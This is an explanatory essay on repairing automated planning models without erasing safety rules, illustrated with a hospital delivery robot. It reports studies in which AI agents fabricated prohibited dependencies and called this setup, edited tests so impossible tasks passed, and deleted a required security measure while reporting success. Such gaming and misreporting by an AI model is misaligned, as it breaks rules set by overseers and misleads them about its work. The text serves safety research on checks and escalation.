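Excuses are particularly likely to change facts of this kind, because good ones, as Göbelbecker and colleagues define them, mostly change static facts. Maps are usually static, and so are permissions, since there is little point in requiring a permission that the robot can grant itself.

Suppose the hospital model also had an action for opening closed rooms:

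```
(:action open
  :parameters (?x ?y - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?x) (connected ?x ?y)
                     (permitted ?y))
  :effect (not (closed ?y)))
```

The robot has no permission to open the corridor, and no action can give it permission. Adding "the corridor is open" to the initial state would make the task solvable, but it would not be a good excuse, because the robot could open the corridor itself if it had permission. Working backwards from what the plan needs leads to a better excuse, "the robot has permission to open the corridor".

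This answer is useful to a person because it identifies the decision someone has to make. But if a program applies the excuse to its own model and continues, the robot acts as if it had permission, even though no one has given it.

### Three things an edit can mean

Whether an edit is acceptable depends on what it is supposed to represent. It can correct a mistaken belief about the world, ask someone to change the world, or change a rule. The same edit can often be any of these:

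| Edit | As a correction | As a request | As a change of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add connected(lobby, lift) | The door exists, but the map lacks it. | Someone should unlock or build a door. | Robots may now use the lift. |
| Delete closed(corridor) | Staff have already reopened the corridor. | Staff should finish their work and reopen it. | This closure does not apply to robots. |
| Remove "y is not closed" from move | Closures never applied to robots. | – | Closures no longer apply to robots. |
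| Make inspect open y | An inspection already ends a closure. | Staff should reopen each room after its inspection. | Robots may now end closures. |
| Remove "closed" everywhere | The hospital stopped closing rooms long ago. | – | The hospital gives up closures. |

Caglar and colleagues drew part of this distinction by writing prompts that asked for changes to the world rather than corrections. The distinction matters because a change to the world needs a different justification from a correction.

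A correction needs evidence that the edited model already matches the world. The robot's camera might show that the barrier in the corridor is gone, or a floor plan might include a door that the model omits. The planner can then use the new model immediately.

A request needs someone who can carry it out, and the edited model is false until they do. If the robot asks a cleaner to reopen the corridor, it should keep treating the corridor as closed until the cleaner confirms that it is open or the robot sees that it is.

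Someone with the authority to change a safety rule must decide whether to change it, and that may not be the person who gave the robot its task. For example, a nurse can send a robot to a ward, but the infection control team may be responsible for closing the ward.

The failed search itself is only weak evidence for a correction. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the list of closures is out of date, a 2% chance that the map lacks the door, and a 96% chance that both are right. (For simplicity, assume that they are never both wrong.) Staff know the building, so they are only a tenth as likely to send the robot to the ward when it cannot get there. Once they have given the order, the relative weights of the three possibilities are 2, 2 and 9.6. The probability that the model is right and the ward is out of reach is therefore

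9.6 / (2 + 2 + 9.6) ≈ 71%

A repair program does not consider this possibility, because it accepts only edits that make the task solvable.

It is also easy to mistake a rule violation for a legitimate action. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studied AI agents that install the software a program needs to run. The study made one required package impossible to obtain and, in some runs, explicitly prohibited the agents from writing a substitute. One agent mentioned this rule twice in its notes and checked whether it could get the real package. When it could not, it wrote a fake one and described it as "the expected environment setup". Another agent repeated the rule and concluded that it should report failure, but then decided that it was only "providing the missing dependency". These notes may not reveal why the agents acted as they did, but they show that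 an agent can restate a rule and still describe breaking it as part of the job.

### Who makes the change?

An excuse is meant for a person, but nothing in Göbelbecker and colleagues' method enforces this. For the hospital task, the planner can return this sequence:

```
open-room(corridor)
move(lobby, corridor)
move(corridor, ward)
```

The robot cannot carry out the first step. A controller that skipped it and carried out the other two would drive the robot into the closed corridor. The change therefore has to be sent to someone as a request before the robot starts moving.

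Environment design assumes that someone can change the surroundings. As Pozanco and colleagues describe it, a program modifies a set of actions so that the resulting model allows or prevents certain kinds of plans. It searches the permissible changes, usually removals of actions, for those that score best on some measure. One use is to make an agent's goal easier to recognise. For example, a hospital could close a shared corridor so that ward and pharmacy visitors have to take separate routes from the entrance. The result is useful only if the hospital can actually close that corridor, so the permissible changes have to be ones that someone can make.

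A list of permitted changes could also help. The hospital might let a program suggest unlocking certain doors but never let it suggest ending a closure. Staff would then decide what may change ahead of time, rather than when a robot is stuck and someone is waiting. But they would have to think of the useful changes in advance, and a change that is harmless in one task could be harmful in another.

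People often restrict actions on purpose, as they do in environment design. Pozanco and colleagues point out that the term "model repair" presupposes that the actions are flawed. In the office workflow from their work on shielding, for instance, the extra precondition is there to block an outcome. A program asked to make that outcome possible again could delete the precondition. That would meet the program's standard for a valid repair, even though the precondition was working as intended.

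RADAR, a system that helps people such as fire commanders make plans, leaves the decision to its user. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) describes how it finds landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet. RADAR warns the commander if a landmark is out of reach, and if the obstacle is a lack of resources, it suggests getting more. In one scenario, the commander tries to send big fire engines to a burning building, but the station does not have enough. RADAR blocks the step rather than treating the missing engines as available, and the commander requests more. In both of the paper's scenarios, the plan goes ahead once the commander has made the request, so they do not show what happens if the request is refused.

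The commander can also change RADAR's model. In an example from the 2024 book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, the model requires the commander to alert the fire chief before deploying big engines and before deploying rescuers. The commander does not know this and asks RADAR to explain its plan. RADAR points out the two preconditions. The commander accepts the one for rescuers but rejects the one for big engines, and RADAR makes a new plan without the rejected precondition.

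Rejecting the precondition is the same kind of edit as removing "y is not closed" from move. It may correct the model, because the commander knows the procedures better than the modeller did. It may also change a rule, in which case it matters whose rule it is. If the fire chief has to keep some engines in reserve for other fires, the alert protects people outside the commander's operation, and the commander may have no right to skip it. *RADAR-X* (2020), which describes a later version of the system, assumes that the user is an expert and responsible for the final plan. This is a good reason to trust the user's knowledge, but responsibility for a plan does not give them authority over every rule that affects it.

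Vadlamudi and colleagues asked seven people whether an alert should stop a plan from going ahead. Four said it should, and three preferred a warning they could ignore. The researchers suggest that RADAR could learn when users can safely proceed and show only a warning in those cases. This might work well for unnecessary alerts. But if RADAR learned from what users did rather than from whether their actions were safe, a rule that people often broke would gradually become a warning they could ignore.

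### Explaining the obstacle without removing it

Another option is to leave the task unsolvable and tell the user what prevents a plan. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* that an excuse may not be enough for someone to understand why there was no plan. Their method instead identifies a step that every plan would need and that the robot cannot achieve.

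In their first example, a customer wants one taxi for four people, but the booking system offers two because a new city rule limits each taxi to two passengers. An excuse might be "if the taxi could take four people", but the customer would not learn from it that this would be illegal. The explanation is that the trip would require the taxi to hold three passengers at some point, which the new rule forbids.

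The method assumes that the user expected a plan to exist because they were missing some information. Suppose a nurse does not know about closures in the hospital. The explanation takes three steps:

1. Find out which information the nurse needs. If the predicate "closed" is left out of the model, the task has a plan, and if it is included, there is none. The nurse therefore has to know about closures.
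2. Return to the simpler model without closures and find its landmarks. The only route to the ward goes through the corridor, so every plan requires the robot to be there at some point.
3. Add the closures again and test the landmarks in order. The first one that the robot cannot achieve is being in the corridor.

The nurse learns that the corridor is closed and that the robot would have to go through it. The simpler model in the second step is the same one left by the last of the five edits, which removes "closed" everywhere. Here, the program uses that model only to work out what a plan would need, and the robot never acts on it. Pozanco and colleagues' survey lists this work among methods that change the initial state to make a task solvable, but the work leaves the original task unchanged.

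The method can also explain why a user's suggestion would fail. In another example, a planetary rover reports that it cannot collect both a rock sample and a soil sample. The operator asks why it does not get the rock from one place and the soil from another. The program adds this suggestion to the task as a constraint on the plan, then explains that the way to the rock crosses rough ground that the rover cannot cross and that is missing from the operator's map.

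Sreedharan and colleagues used dialogues about delivering a package to test whether people like such explanations. In one study, 37 of 39 participants preferred an explanation that named the impossible step over a list of failed plans. In another, about three quarters of roughly 60 participants preferred explanations that included the impossible step over one that only showed how a single plan fails. The studies measured preferences, not how well people understood the problem, and did not include excuses as an option.

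In a separate test, the program also explained all 40 unsolvable tasks within the limit of 100 minutes each. Average times ranged from 8 seconds in Blocksworld to 34 minutes in a version of Rovers with too little energy. In most domains, the user needed only part of the model. In Satellite, the explanations contained an average of 6 pieces of information about the model, compared with 43.6 in the full model. In one resource-limited domain, though, they contained 843 out of 881.

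An explanation like this leaves the rule in place, but the nurse still has to decide whether to wait, ask for the corridor to be reopened or find another way to deliver what the robot is carrying. Excuses are more helpful for making that decision, so it may make sense to provide both.

### What if the rule is the mistake?

An unnecessary precondition is a familiar modelling error, and a program that could never remove preconditions would leave all such errors in place. Bercher and colleagues note that an incorrect model can exclude plans that would work in the real world. Excluding such plans can do harm, for example if it stops a robot from delivering urgent medicine.

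The evidence needed to show such an error depends on the type of precondition. "The rooms are connected" is a physical condition. If someone sees the robot drive straight from the lobby to the lift, the two must be connected. "The room is not closed" may refer only to a sign on the door, which cannot stop the robot. Seeing the robot drive past the sign shows that it can enter, but not that it is allowed to.

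Example plans are ambiguous because the robot may have broken a safety rule when it carried them out. Suppose a nurse watches a robot go through a corridor and writes down its route. A repair method will treat the route as a plan that must work, and may remove the rule that closes the corridor to make it work. But the nurse may have seen the robot violate that rule. The route would be much better evidence if the person responsible for closures had confirmed that the robot should be able to use it.

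A program could therefore remove physical preconditions when example plans contradict them, but require the responsible person's approval before removing a rule. Ordinary PDDL preconditions have no label that marks them as rules, so someone has to add one, and some conditions will be hard to classify. For example, if a corridor is closed because its floor is wet, the closure is a rule, but the robot's wheels may also slip there.

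People are also more likely to notice when a program keeps an unnecessary precondition than when it removes a necessary rule. If it keeps the precondition, the task remains unsolvable and someone will probably complain. If it removes the rule, the robot arrives at the ward and nothing seems to be wrong. This is a reason to be more careful about removing rules, even when most suspicious preconditions turn out to be errors.

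Sometimes a safety rule needs an exception. Suppose only freshly disinfected robots may enter closed rooms. The condition "y is not closed" in the move action is then too strict. The usual atomic edits can remove it, which lets every robot into closed rooms, but they cannot replace it with "y is not closed or the robot is disinfected". A modeller could express the exception with a second version of move that requires disinfection instead, but methods that edit existing actions cannot add one.

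### Software agents given impossible tasks

AI agents that write software can often edit the tests their work has to pass, so they can remove an obstacle without asking anyone. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, told them to follow the specification, and counted every passing solution as cheating. On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one test had the wrong expected result and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, report 81% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on conflicting SWE-bench tasks. They also describe an agent that deleted a security measure the task had told it to preserve, then reported that all tests passed. Giving agents a way to report the problem often helps.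 When GPT-5 could stop and flag a task for a human, its cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight models on solvable problems with faulty tests. A reporting tool reduced cheating from 23.6% to 15.0%, and a written policy reduced it to 9.7%. With both, the rate was 5.3%, and six of the models did not cheat at all. In Matter's experiments with missing packages, a reporting tool alone made no difference: both models tested created a fake package in all 16 of their runs. When the instructions also prohibited fakes and filing a report ended the run, neither model created any.

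## How can a repaired model be checked against its safety rules?

A planner can also search for ways to break a rule. To check a repaired hospital model, one can write the forbidden situation as the goal of a second task, a companion to the first, and run the planner on it. The companion task has the same rooms, initial state and actions as the repaired task, but its goal is for the robot to be in a closed room:

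```
(:goal (exists (?x - room)
         (and (at ?x) (closed ?x))))
```

If the planner finds a plan, the repair fails the check, and the plan shows how the robot could break the rule. If no plan exists, the repair passes. The original model passes because the robot cannot leave the lobby. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) credits Albarghouthi and colleagues with the idea of using the opposite of a safety property as a planner's goal.

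A repair that removes "y is not closed" from the move action fails the check, because one move takes the robot into the corridor while the corridor is still marked as closed. A repair that makes the inspect action put the robot in the room it inspects fails for the same reason.

Other edits pass the check even though they send the robot through the same corridor. If the repair deletes closed(corridor) from the initial state, the model has no closed room left to enter. If the repair makes inspecting a room also open it, the corridor no longer counts as closed when the robot moves. If the repair removes the predicate "closed" from the whole model, the companion goal uses a predicate that no longer exists. A planner should report an error, but a program that treated the missing facts as false would let the repair pass.

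### Keeping a copy of the original closures

These edits pass because the check relies on a list that the repair can change. One remedy is to copy the closures into a separate predicate before the repair starts:

```
(:init ... (closed corridor) (was-closed corridor))
(:goal (exists (?x - room)
         (and (at ?x) (was-closed ?x))))
```

No action mentions was-closed, and no repair may edit it. The table compares the two versions of the check.

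| Edit | Check with current closures | Check with frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Add connected(lobby, lift) | passes | passes |
| Delete closed(corridor) | passes | fails |
| Remove "y is not closed" from move | fails | fails |
| Make inspect open y | passes | fails |
| Remove "closed" everywhere | passes or causes an error | fails |
| Make inspect put the robot in y | fails | fails |

The frozen copy catches every edit that sends the robot into the corridor, even when the edit is correct. If staff have reopened the corridor, deleting closed(corridor) is the right repair, but the check rejects it because the corridor was on the old list. No test of the model alone can avoid this, since the model is the same whether or not the corridor is open. Someone has to supply evidence that the corridor is open and then remove the corridor from both lists.

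The copy also needs care if the robot is sometimes allowed to open rooms. In the version of the model with an open action, a robot with permission could open the corridor and drive through it without breaking any rule. The frozen copy would still report a violation. To avoid this, open can remove the frozen mark too, but only if the robot had permission in the original initial state:

```
:effect (and (not (closed ?y))
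             (when (was-permitted ?y)
                   (not (was-closed ?y))))
```

Without was-permitted, a repair could add the permission, and the robot could then use the open action to erase the frozen mark. Every fact that can lift a rule needs a copy like was-permitted, so someone has to know which facts those are.

The check so far covers only one starting situation. If no rooms are closed at the start, the robot has no closed room to enter, so a repair that drops the condition from move still passes. Shrinah and Eder point out that the existing methods for verifying planning models all needed a specific initial state and a grounded model. The excuse compilation suggests a partial solution, letting the planner close rooms before its first ordinary action. With the robot in the lobby and no rooms closed at the start, there are eight possible sets of closures, and one search covers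 them all. A building with a fifth room would still need a new check.

### Keeping the check away from the repair program

A frozen copy is useful only if the repair program cannot edit it. In a program verification example from *DafnyPro* (2026), a language model had to add loop invariants, which are statements that remain true each time a loop runs, so that a verifier could prove the program correct. The language model also changed the starting value of a variable from a + 1 to a, so the proof would have been about a different program. *DafnyPro* uses a diff-checker to detect such changes to the original code. A planning system could likewise compare the frozen facts and companion goals with the originals before it runs the planner.

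Some repair tools change the requirement on purpose. *Event-B Agent* (2026) repairs formal models and their proofs, and one of its repair rules updates an invariant when a proof about it fails. This makes sense if the invariant was wrong but is risky if it was a safety rule.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps the set of unsafe states fixed and changes only what the controller does. When a car is heading towards an obstacle, for example, braking at the last step may be too late, so the program goes back through earlier steps until it finds an action from which the car can stay safe. For the controllers used in the paper, a repair doesn't change behaviour outside the targeted regions. If the program can't find a safe continuation, it returns "unknown".

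### Does a violation have to lead to the goal?

Shrinah and Eder criticise checks that ignore the robot's goal. In their example, a microwave oven enters an error state if someone starts it with the door open. That state does not lead to heated food, so a planner asked to heat food closes the door first, but a check that ignores the goal still reports the error. Shrinah and Eder worry that designers will respond to these false alarms by restricting the model until useful plans no longer work.

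They therefore count only plans that break the rule and also reach the original goal. A planner can look for these by keeping the original goal and adding a constraint that the rule must be broken at some point. They also exclude plans with unnecessary steps, because the planner could otherwise satisfy this constraint with a pointless detour, so the guarantee holds only for planners that never produce such detours.

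Suppose the lobby also led to a closed storeroom with no other exit. If a repair removed "y is not closed" from move, the companion task would have a plan for entering the storeroom. Shrinah and Eder's method would ignore that plan because the storeroom does not lead to the ward. This is reasonable for today's delivery, but someone may later send the robot to fetch something from the storeroom. A repair to the actions affects every task that shares them, so the broader check seems safer, even if it produces some false alarms. The narrower check makes more sense for a change to one task's initial state.

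### How reliable is a pass?

When a repaired model fails the check, anyone can confirm the failure by running the plan that breaks the safety rule. A pass is harder to confirm because it means that no such plan exists. A planner that runs out of time or memory has not shown this, so that outcome should not count as a pass.

A certifying planner returns evidence along with its answer. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes this evidence as a certificate that an independent program can check. For the original hospital task, the certificate could be a list of the two reachable states. Without relying on the planner's search, the checker would confirm that the initial state is on the list, that neither state has the robot in a closed room, and that every action possible in either state leads to a state on the list.

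Most tasks have far too many states to list, but certificates can often describe large sets of states compactly. In the worst case, however, a certificate can be exponentially long unless NP equals PSPACE, as Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*. They developed certificates for tasks in which actions take time and can overlap. Their method translates the task into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and then checks the output of an existing verification program.

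### Repairing a model that fails

If a repair fails the check, the simplest response is to reject it. Another is to add more edits until the forbidden state is unreachable, which Pozanco and colleagues call planning task shielding.

In their approval workflow, a planner could get an application both escalated over concerns about the client and approved. They suggest either requiring a safe client for direct approval or removing the effect that marks the application as escalated. Either edit makes the flawed state unreachable, which satisfies the formal requirement. But the second edit only removes the record of the problem, because the workflow can still approve the same client.

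Pozanco and colleagues allow three types of edits: adding a precondition, removing an effect that makes a fact true, and adding an effect that makes a fact false. They prove that these edits never create a new plan, because an edited action applies in no more situations than before and leaves no more facts true. The proof assumes that no precondition or goal requires a fact to be false. The hospital model violates this assumption because move requires that a room *not* be closed. Making inspect delete the closed mark is a permitted edit, but it opens a new route.

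They developed several methods for finding a small set of edits:

- AllMin lists every plan without loops that reaches the flawed state. It then uses an optimisation program to find the fewest edits that block them all. A faster version uses only the first 10 or 100 plans, so it may leave others open.
- Search methods try different combinations of edits and run a planner to see whether the flawed state is still reachable. Breadth-first search tries smaller combinations first and so finds a smallest one. Depth-first search and Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, do not guarantee this.
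- Goal-achiever analysis (AGA) looks at the actions that can make the goal true. It is fast but often makes more edits than necessary.

The tests used 40 artificial tasks designed to have a limited number of routes to the flawed state, and 50 tasks from standard planning domains. The table shows how many tasks each method made unsolvable.

| Method | Artificial tasks (40) | Standard tasks (50) |
|---|---|---|
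| AllMin, all plans | 40 | 0 |
| AllMin, first 100 plans | 40 | 9 |
| Breadth-first search | 10 | 32 |
| Depth-first search, up to 15 edits | 20 | 23 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 12 | 21 |
| AGA | 40 | 50 |

AGA was the only method that succeeded on every task. In the largest artificial tasks, it took 11 seconds on average, while AllMin took about 17 minutes, but AGA made 64 edits and AllMin made 40. AllMin performed poorly on the standard tasks because they often have a huge number of plans. Breadth-first search did better there because one or two edits were often enough.

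Some of those edits were strange. In Blocksworld, a method added the precondition that block d be on top of itself, which is impossible, so the action could never be applied. In Satellite, a method required an instrument to be calibrated before the satellite could calibrate it. Pozanco and colleagues suggest excluding some of these edits by restricting which changes a program may make.

More generally, nothing in the definition of shielding protects legitimate goals. Even deleting every action would be a valid solution, though not a smallest one. The experiments confirmed that the flawed states were unreachable but did not test whether the models could still do anything useful.

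The hospital shows how badly this can go. Suppose a repair has removed "y is not closed" from move, and a program now has to keep the robot from being in the closed corridor. Any of these single edits to the ground action move(lobby, corridor) would be enough:

- require the lobby to be connected to itself, which is never true
- stop the action from putting the robot in the corridor
- make the action delete closed(corridor)

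The first two edits block the corridor even on days when it is open. With the third, the robot drives into the closed corridor, and the closed mark disappears as it arrives. The companion task is then unsolvable, but the robot has done what the rule was supposed to prevent. A frozen copy would rule out this edit. Restoring "y is not closed" would be the best repair, but shielding can't do this because it adds only preconditions that require a fact to be true. The modeller would first have to introduce an opposite fact, such as "y is open".

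A more complete check would therefore include both the companion tasks, which must be unsolvable, and ordinary tasks that must have plans, such as reaching the ward when the corridor is open. This works like regression tests in programming, which developers run after each change to make sure that existing features still work.

### Requiring a property of some plan or every plan

Gigante and colleagues combine both requirements in one of their definitions. They start with a planning task and a property that its plans should have, written in a logic for sequences of states. A counterfactual scenario is the task with the fewest changes that meets one of two conditions:

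- In an *existential* scenario, at least one plan has the property.
- In a *universal* scenario, at least one plan exists and every plan has the property.

In the delivery example, once the driver is at the depot with the truck, a user may want to know how the truck could visit the coffee shop before the butchery. An existential scenario relaxes the conditions for driving so that the truck can go directly from the coffee shop to the butchery. If the user wants the truck to always return to the depot after its deliveries, a universal scenario can add "the truck is at the depot" to the goal.

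The existential version is too weak for a safety rule. Suppose a repair connects the lobby to the lift and also removes "y is not closed" from move. Some plan now avoids the closed corridor by using the lift, but another goes through the corridor, and the planner might return that one. Only the universal version rejects this repair. It also rejects a repair that leaves the task without any plan, which shielding would accept.

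Even the universal version covers only plans that reach the goal, so it would ignore the closed storeroom, as Shrinah and Eder's method does. Gigante and colleagues also leave out plans that return to an earlier state, since a shorter plan would also reach the goal. If the property refers to the current list of closures, deleting closed(corridor) satisfies it, so the property would have to refer to a frozen copy of the list.

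The scenarios may change the initial state, the goal or the preconditions of actions. Gigante and colleagues exclude changes to effects, partly because an action could then gain the whole goal as an effect. They also count changes to preconditions in an unusual way, with each edit allowing or forbidding an action in one complete state of the world. In the hospital, letting the robot enter the closed corridor only when everything else is exactly as it is now would count as one edit. Removing the precondition "the corridor is not closed" from the same ground action would count as 2²⁵ edits, or about 34 million, because 25 other facts could each be true or false.

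This favours narrow exceptions over general changes to a rule. A narrow exception harms other tasks less, but the robot still enters the closed corridor.

Gigante and colleagues prove that deciding whether a scenario exists within a given number of edits is usually PSPACE-complete, like planning itself. For changes to the initial state, the reasoning is the same as for excuses. For an existential scenario with changed preconditions, they add a second version of each action that has no preconditions. The number of edits needed is then the fewest times that a plan with the desired property must use these added versions.

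The exception is a universal scenario with changed preconditions. Each edit covers only one state, so blocking every bad plan may take exponentially many edits, and just writing them down could take exponential time. Gigante and colleagues show that the problem is in NEXPᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time with a subroutine that answers NP questions in a single step. They do not know whether it is that hard.

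### Safety rules as constraints on repair

The methods above check a finished repair or start from a single task. Sheng and Bercher instead use their patterns of actions to make such requirements part of the repair problem. Each constraint has four parts: an initial state, a goal, a pattern, and a type that defines how the pattern relates to the plans. A repair must satisfy every constraint, so one set of constraints can cover many tasks.

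The companion task is a special case. If a constraint requires every plan to match a pattern that nothing can match, it is satisfied only when the task has no plan with at least one action. Similarly, requiring that some plan match a pattern that everything matches ensures that an ordinary task remains solvable. (The initial state must not already satisfy the goal, because their definition leaves out the empty plan.)

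Leaving the goal empty makes a constraint broader, because every sequence of actions that the robot can carry out then counts as a plan. The rule also applies to sequences that lead nowhere, such as a trip to the storeroom. Sheng and Bercher do this for Blocksworld, where the robot should not pick up a second block before dropping the first:

```
always (pick → next (not pick until drop))
```

Read literally, this formula is too strict. It requires a drop to follow every pick, but with an empty goal, a sequence that stops right after a pick is also a plan. The repair would therefore have to make picking impossible. A better version would state only that no second pick comes before a drop:

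```
always (pick → not next (not drop until pick))
```

A written rule can thus contain a mistake as easily as a model can, and a repair program would enforce the mistake.

The patterns describe actions, not states. A constraint could forbid any move into the corridor by name, which would exclude a repair that makes inspections open the corridor, even without a frozen copy. But it would allow a repair that makes the inspect action put the robot in the corridor, because the forbidden action never occurs. A rule about the robot's location would exclude that repair. Sheng and Bercher suggest combining their framework with that of Gigante and colleagues so that rules could refer to both actions and states.

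Both papers are theoretical and do not test a repair program, so it is unclear how well such a method would work on a typical hospital model.

### When may someone update the frozen copy?

These checks cannot establish whether staff have reopened the corridor. That requires a procedure for changing the records that the checks rely on. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a procedure for AI agents that write software and store information between tasks.

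In their example, an agent's memory contains an old record that a branch of a project is unprotected. The agent therefore plans to overwrite the branch's history, although the project now forbids this. Blocking the action would prevent the damage once, but the false record would remain and could cause the same mistake later. StateWise handles such a record in several steps:

1. It removes or changes one record at a time and lets the agent plan again. If the planned action changes, that record matters to the decision.
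2. It checks whether the record is still valid. For facts that a program can observe, such as a branch's protection status, it inspects the project without changing anything. For a developer's intentions, it asks the developer.
3. If there is suitable evidence that the record is wrong, it replaces the active value. It keeps the old record along with the evidence for the correction.
4. The agent plans again, and a separate check compares the new action with the corrected records, the safety rules and the agent's permissions.

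If the evidence is insufficient or the final check fails, the agent stops without acting.

Like a search for an excuse, the first step changes a fact and checks what difference that makes, but StateWise accepts a helpful change as true only once it has evidence. In the hospital, if the infection control team decides when a closure ends, the robot's camera would not provide enough evidence, so the robot would have to ask the team. Once they confirm that the corridor is open, the system can update the frozen copy, record who confirmed it, and run the companion task again.

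Peng and colleagues tested the method on 150 programming tasks, of which 125 required the agent to act and 25 required it to stop. They changed one relevant record in each task to see how much harm a single error could do.

| Condition | Correct and safe | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

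Deleting the suspicious record prevented most unsafe actions, but the agent then often lacked the information it needed to finish the task. Asking a person to approve each action prevented all unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of the outcomes were correct. StateWise did better than an agent that had the correct record from the start, probably because it added checks and a second round of planning as well as correcting the record.

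Most of the benefit came from finding evidence and saving the correction. Removing the step that determines whether a record is valid lowered the success rate by 78.7 percentage points, while removing the final check lowered it by only 2.7 points. The final check still matters for safety because it is meant for the rare cases in which the earlier steps go wrong.

The corrections also carried over to later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared the agent's conversation and workspace after each task but kept its stored records. With StateWise, the agent completed all three later tasks correctly and safely in 90.6% of the sequences.

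These results are encouraging, but each task contained only one faulty record, and the developers' answers were simulated. A real developer might misunderstand the question or approve a change without the authority to do so. There were no unsafe actions in 150 tasks, but their true rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 2%.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

A companion task can test a rule only if someone has written it as a goal. In the hospital, the connection from the lobby to the lift passes every check described so far. If the hospital left out this connection on purpose, to keep the lift free for patients on stretchers, the check would need a separate rule that robots must not enter the lift. The model cannot express the more precise rule that robots must keep out when a patient needs the lift, because it has no facts about patients.

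In other cases, no rule exists because nobody has needed one. As long as robots could not reach the lift, the hospital had no reason to decide whether they may use it. A repair that opens a new route can therefore create a safety question that did not exist when the modeller wrote the rules.

The checks also cover only what happens in the model. A closure missing from the original list is missing from the frozen copy too. If the model omits a door, the planner may prove that a room is out of reach when the robot can enter it through that door.

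A program can at least help people notice when they need a new rule, by comparing what the robot could reach before and after a repair and listing the differences for the person responsible. With the new connection, the list would contain only the lift and the ward, since the robot could previously be only in the lobby. Someone who knows the hospital might see "lift" on that list and remember the stretchers.
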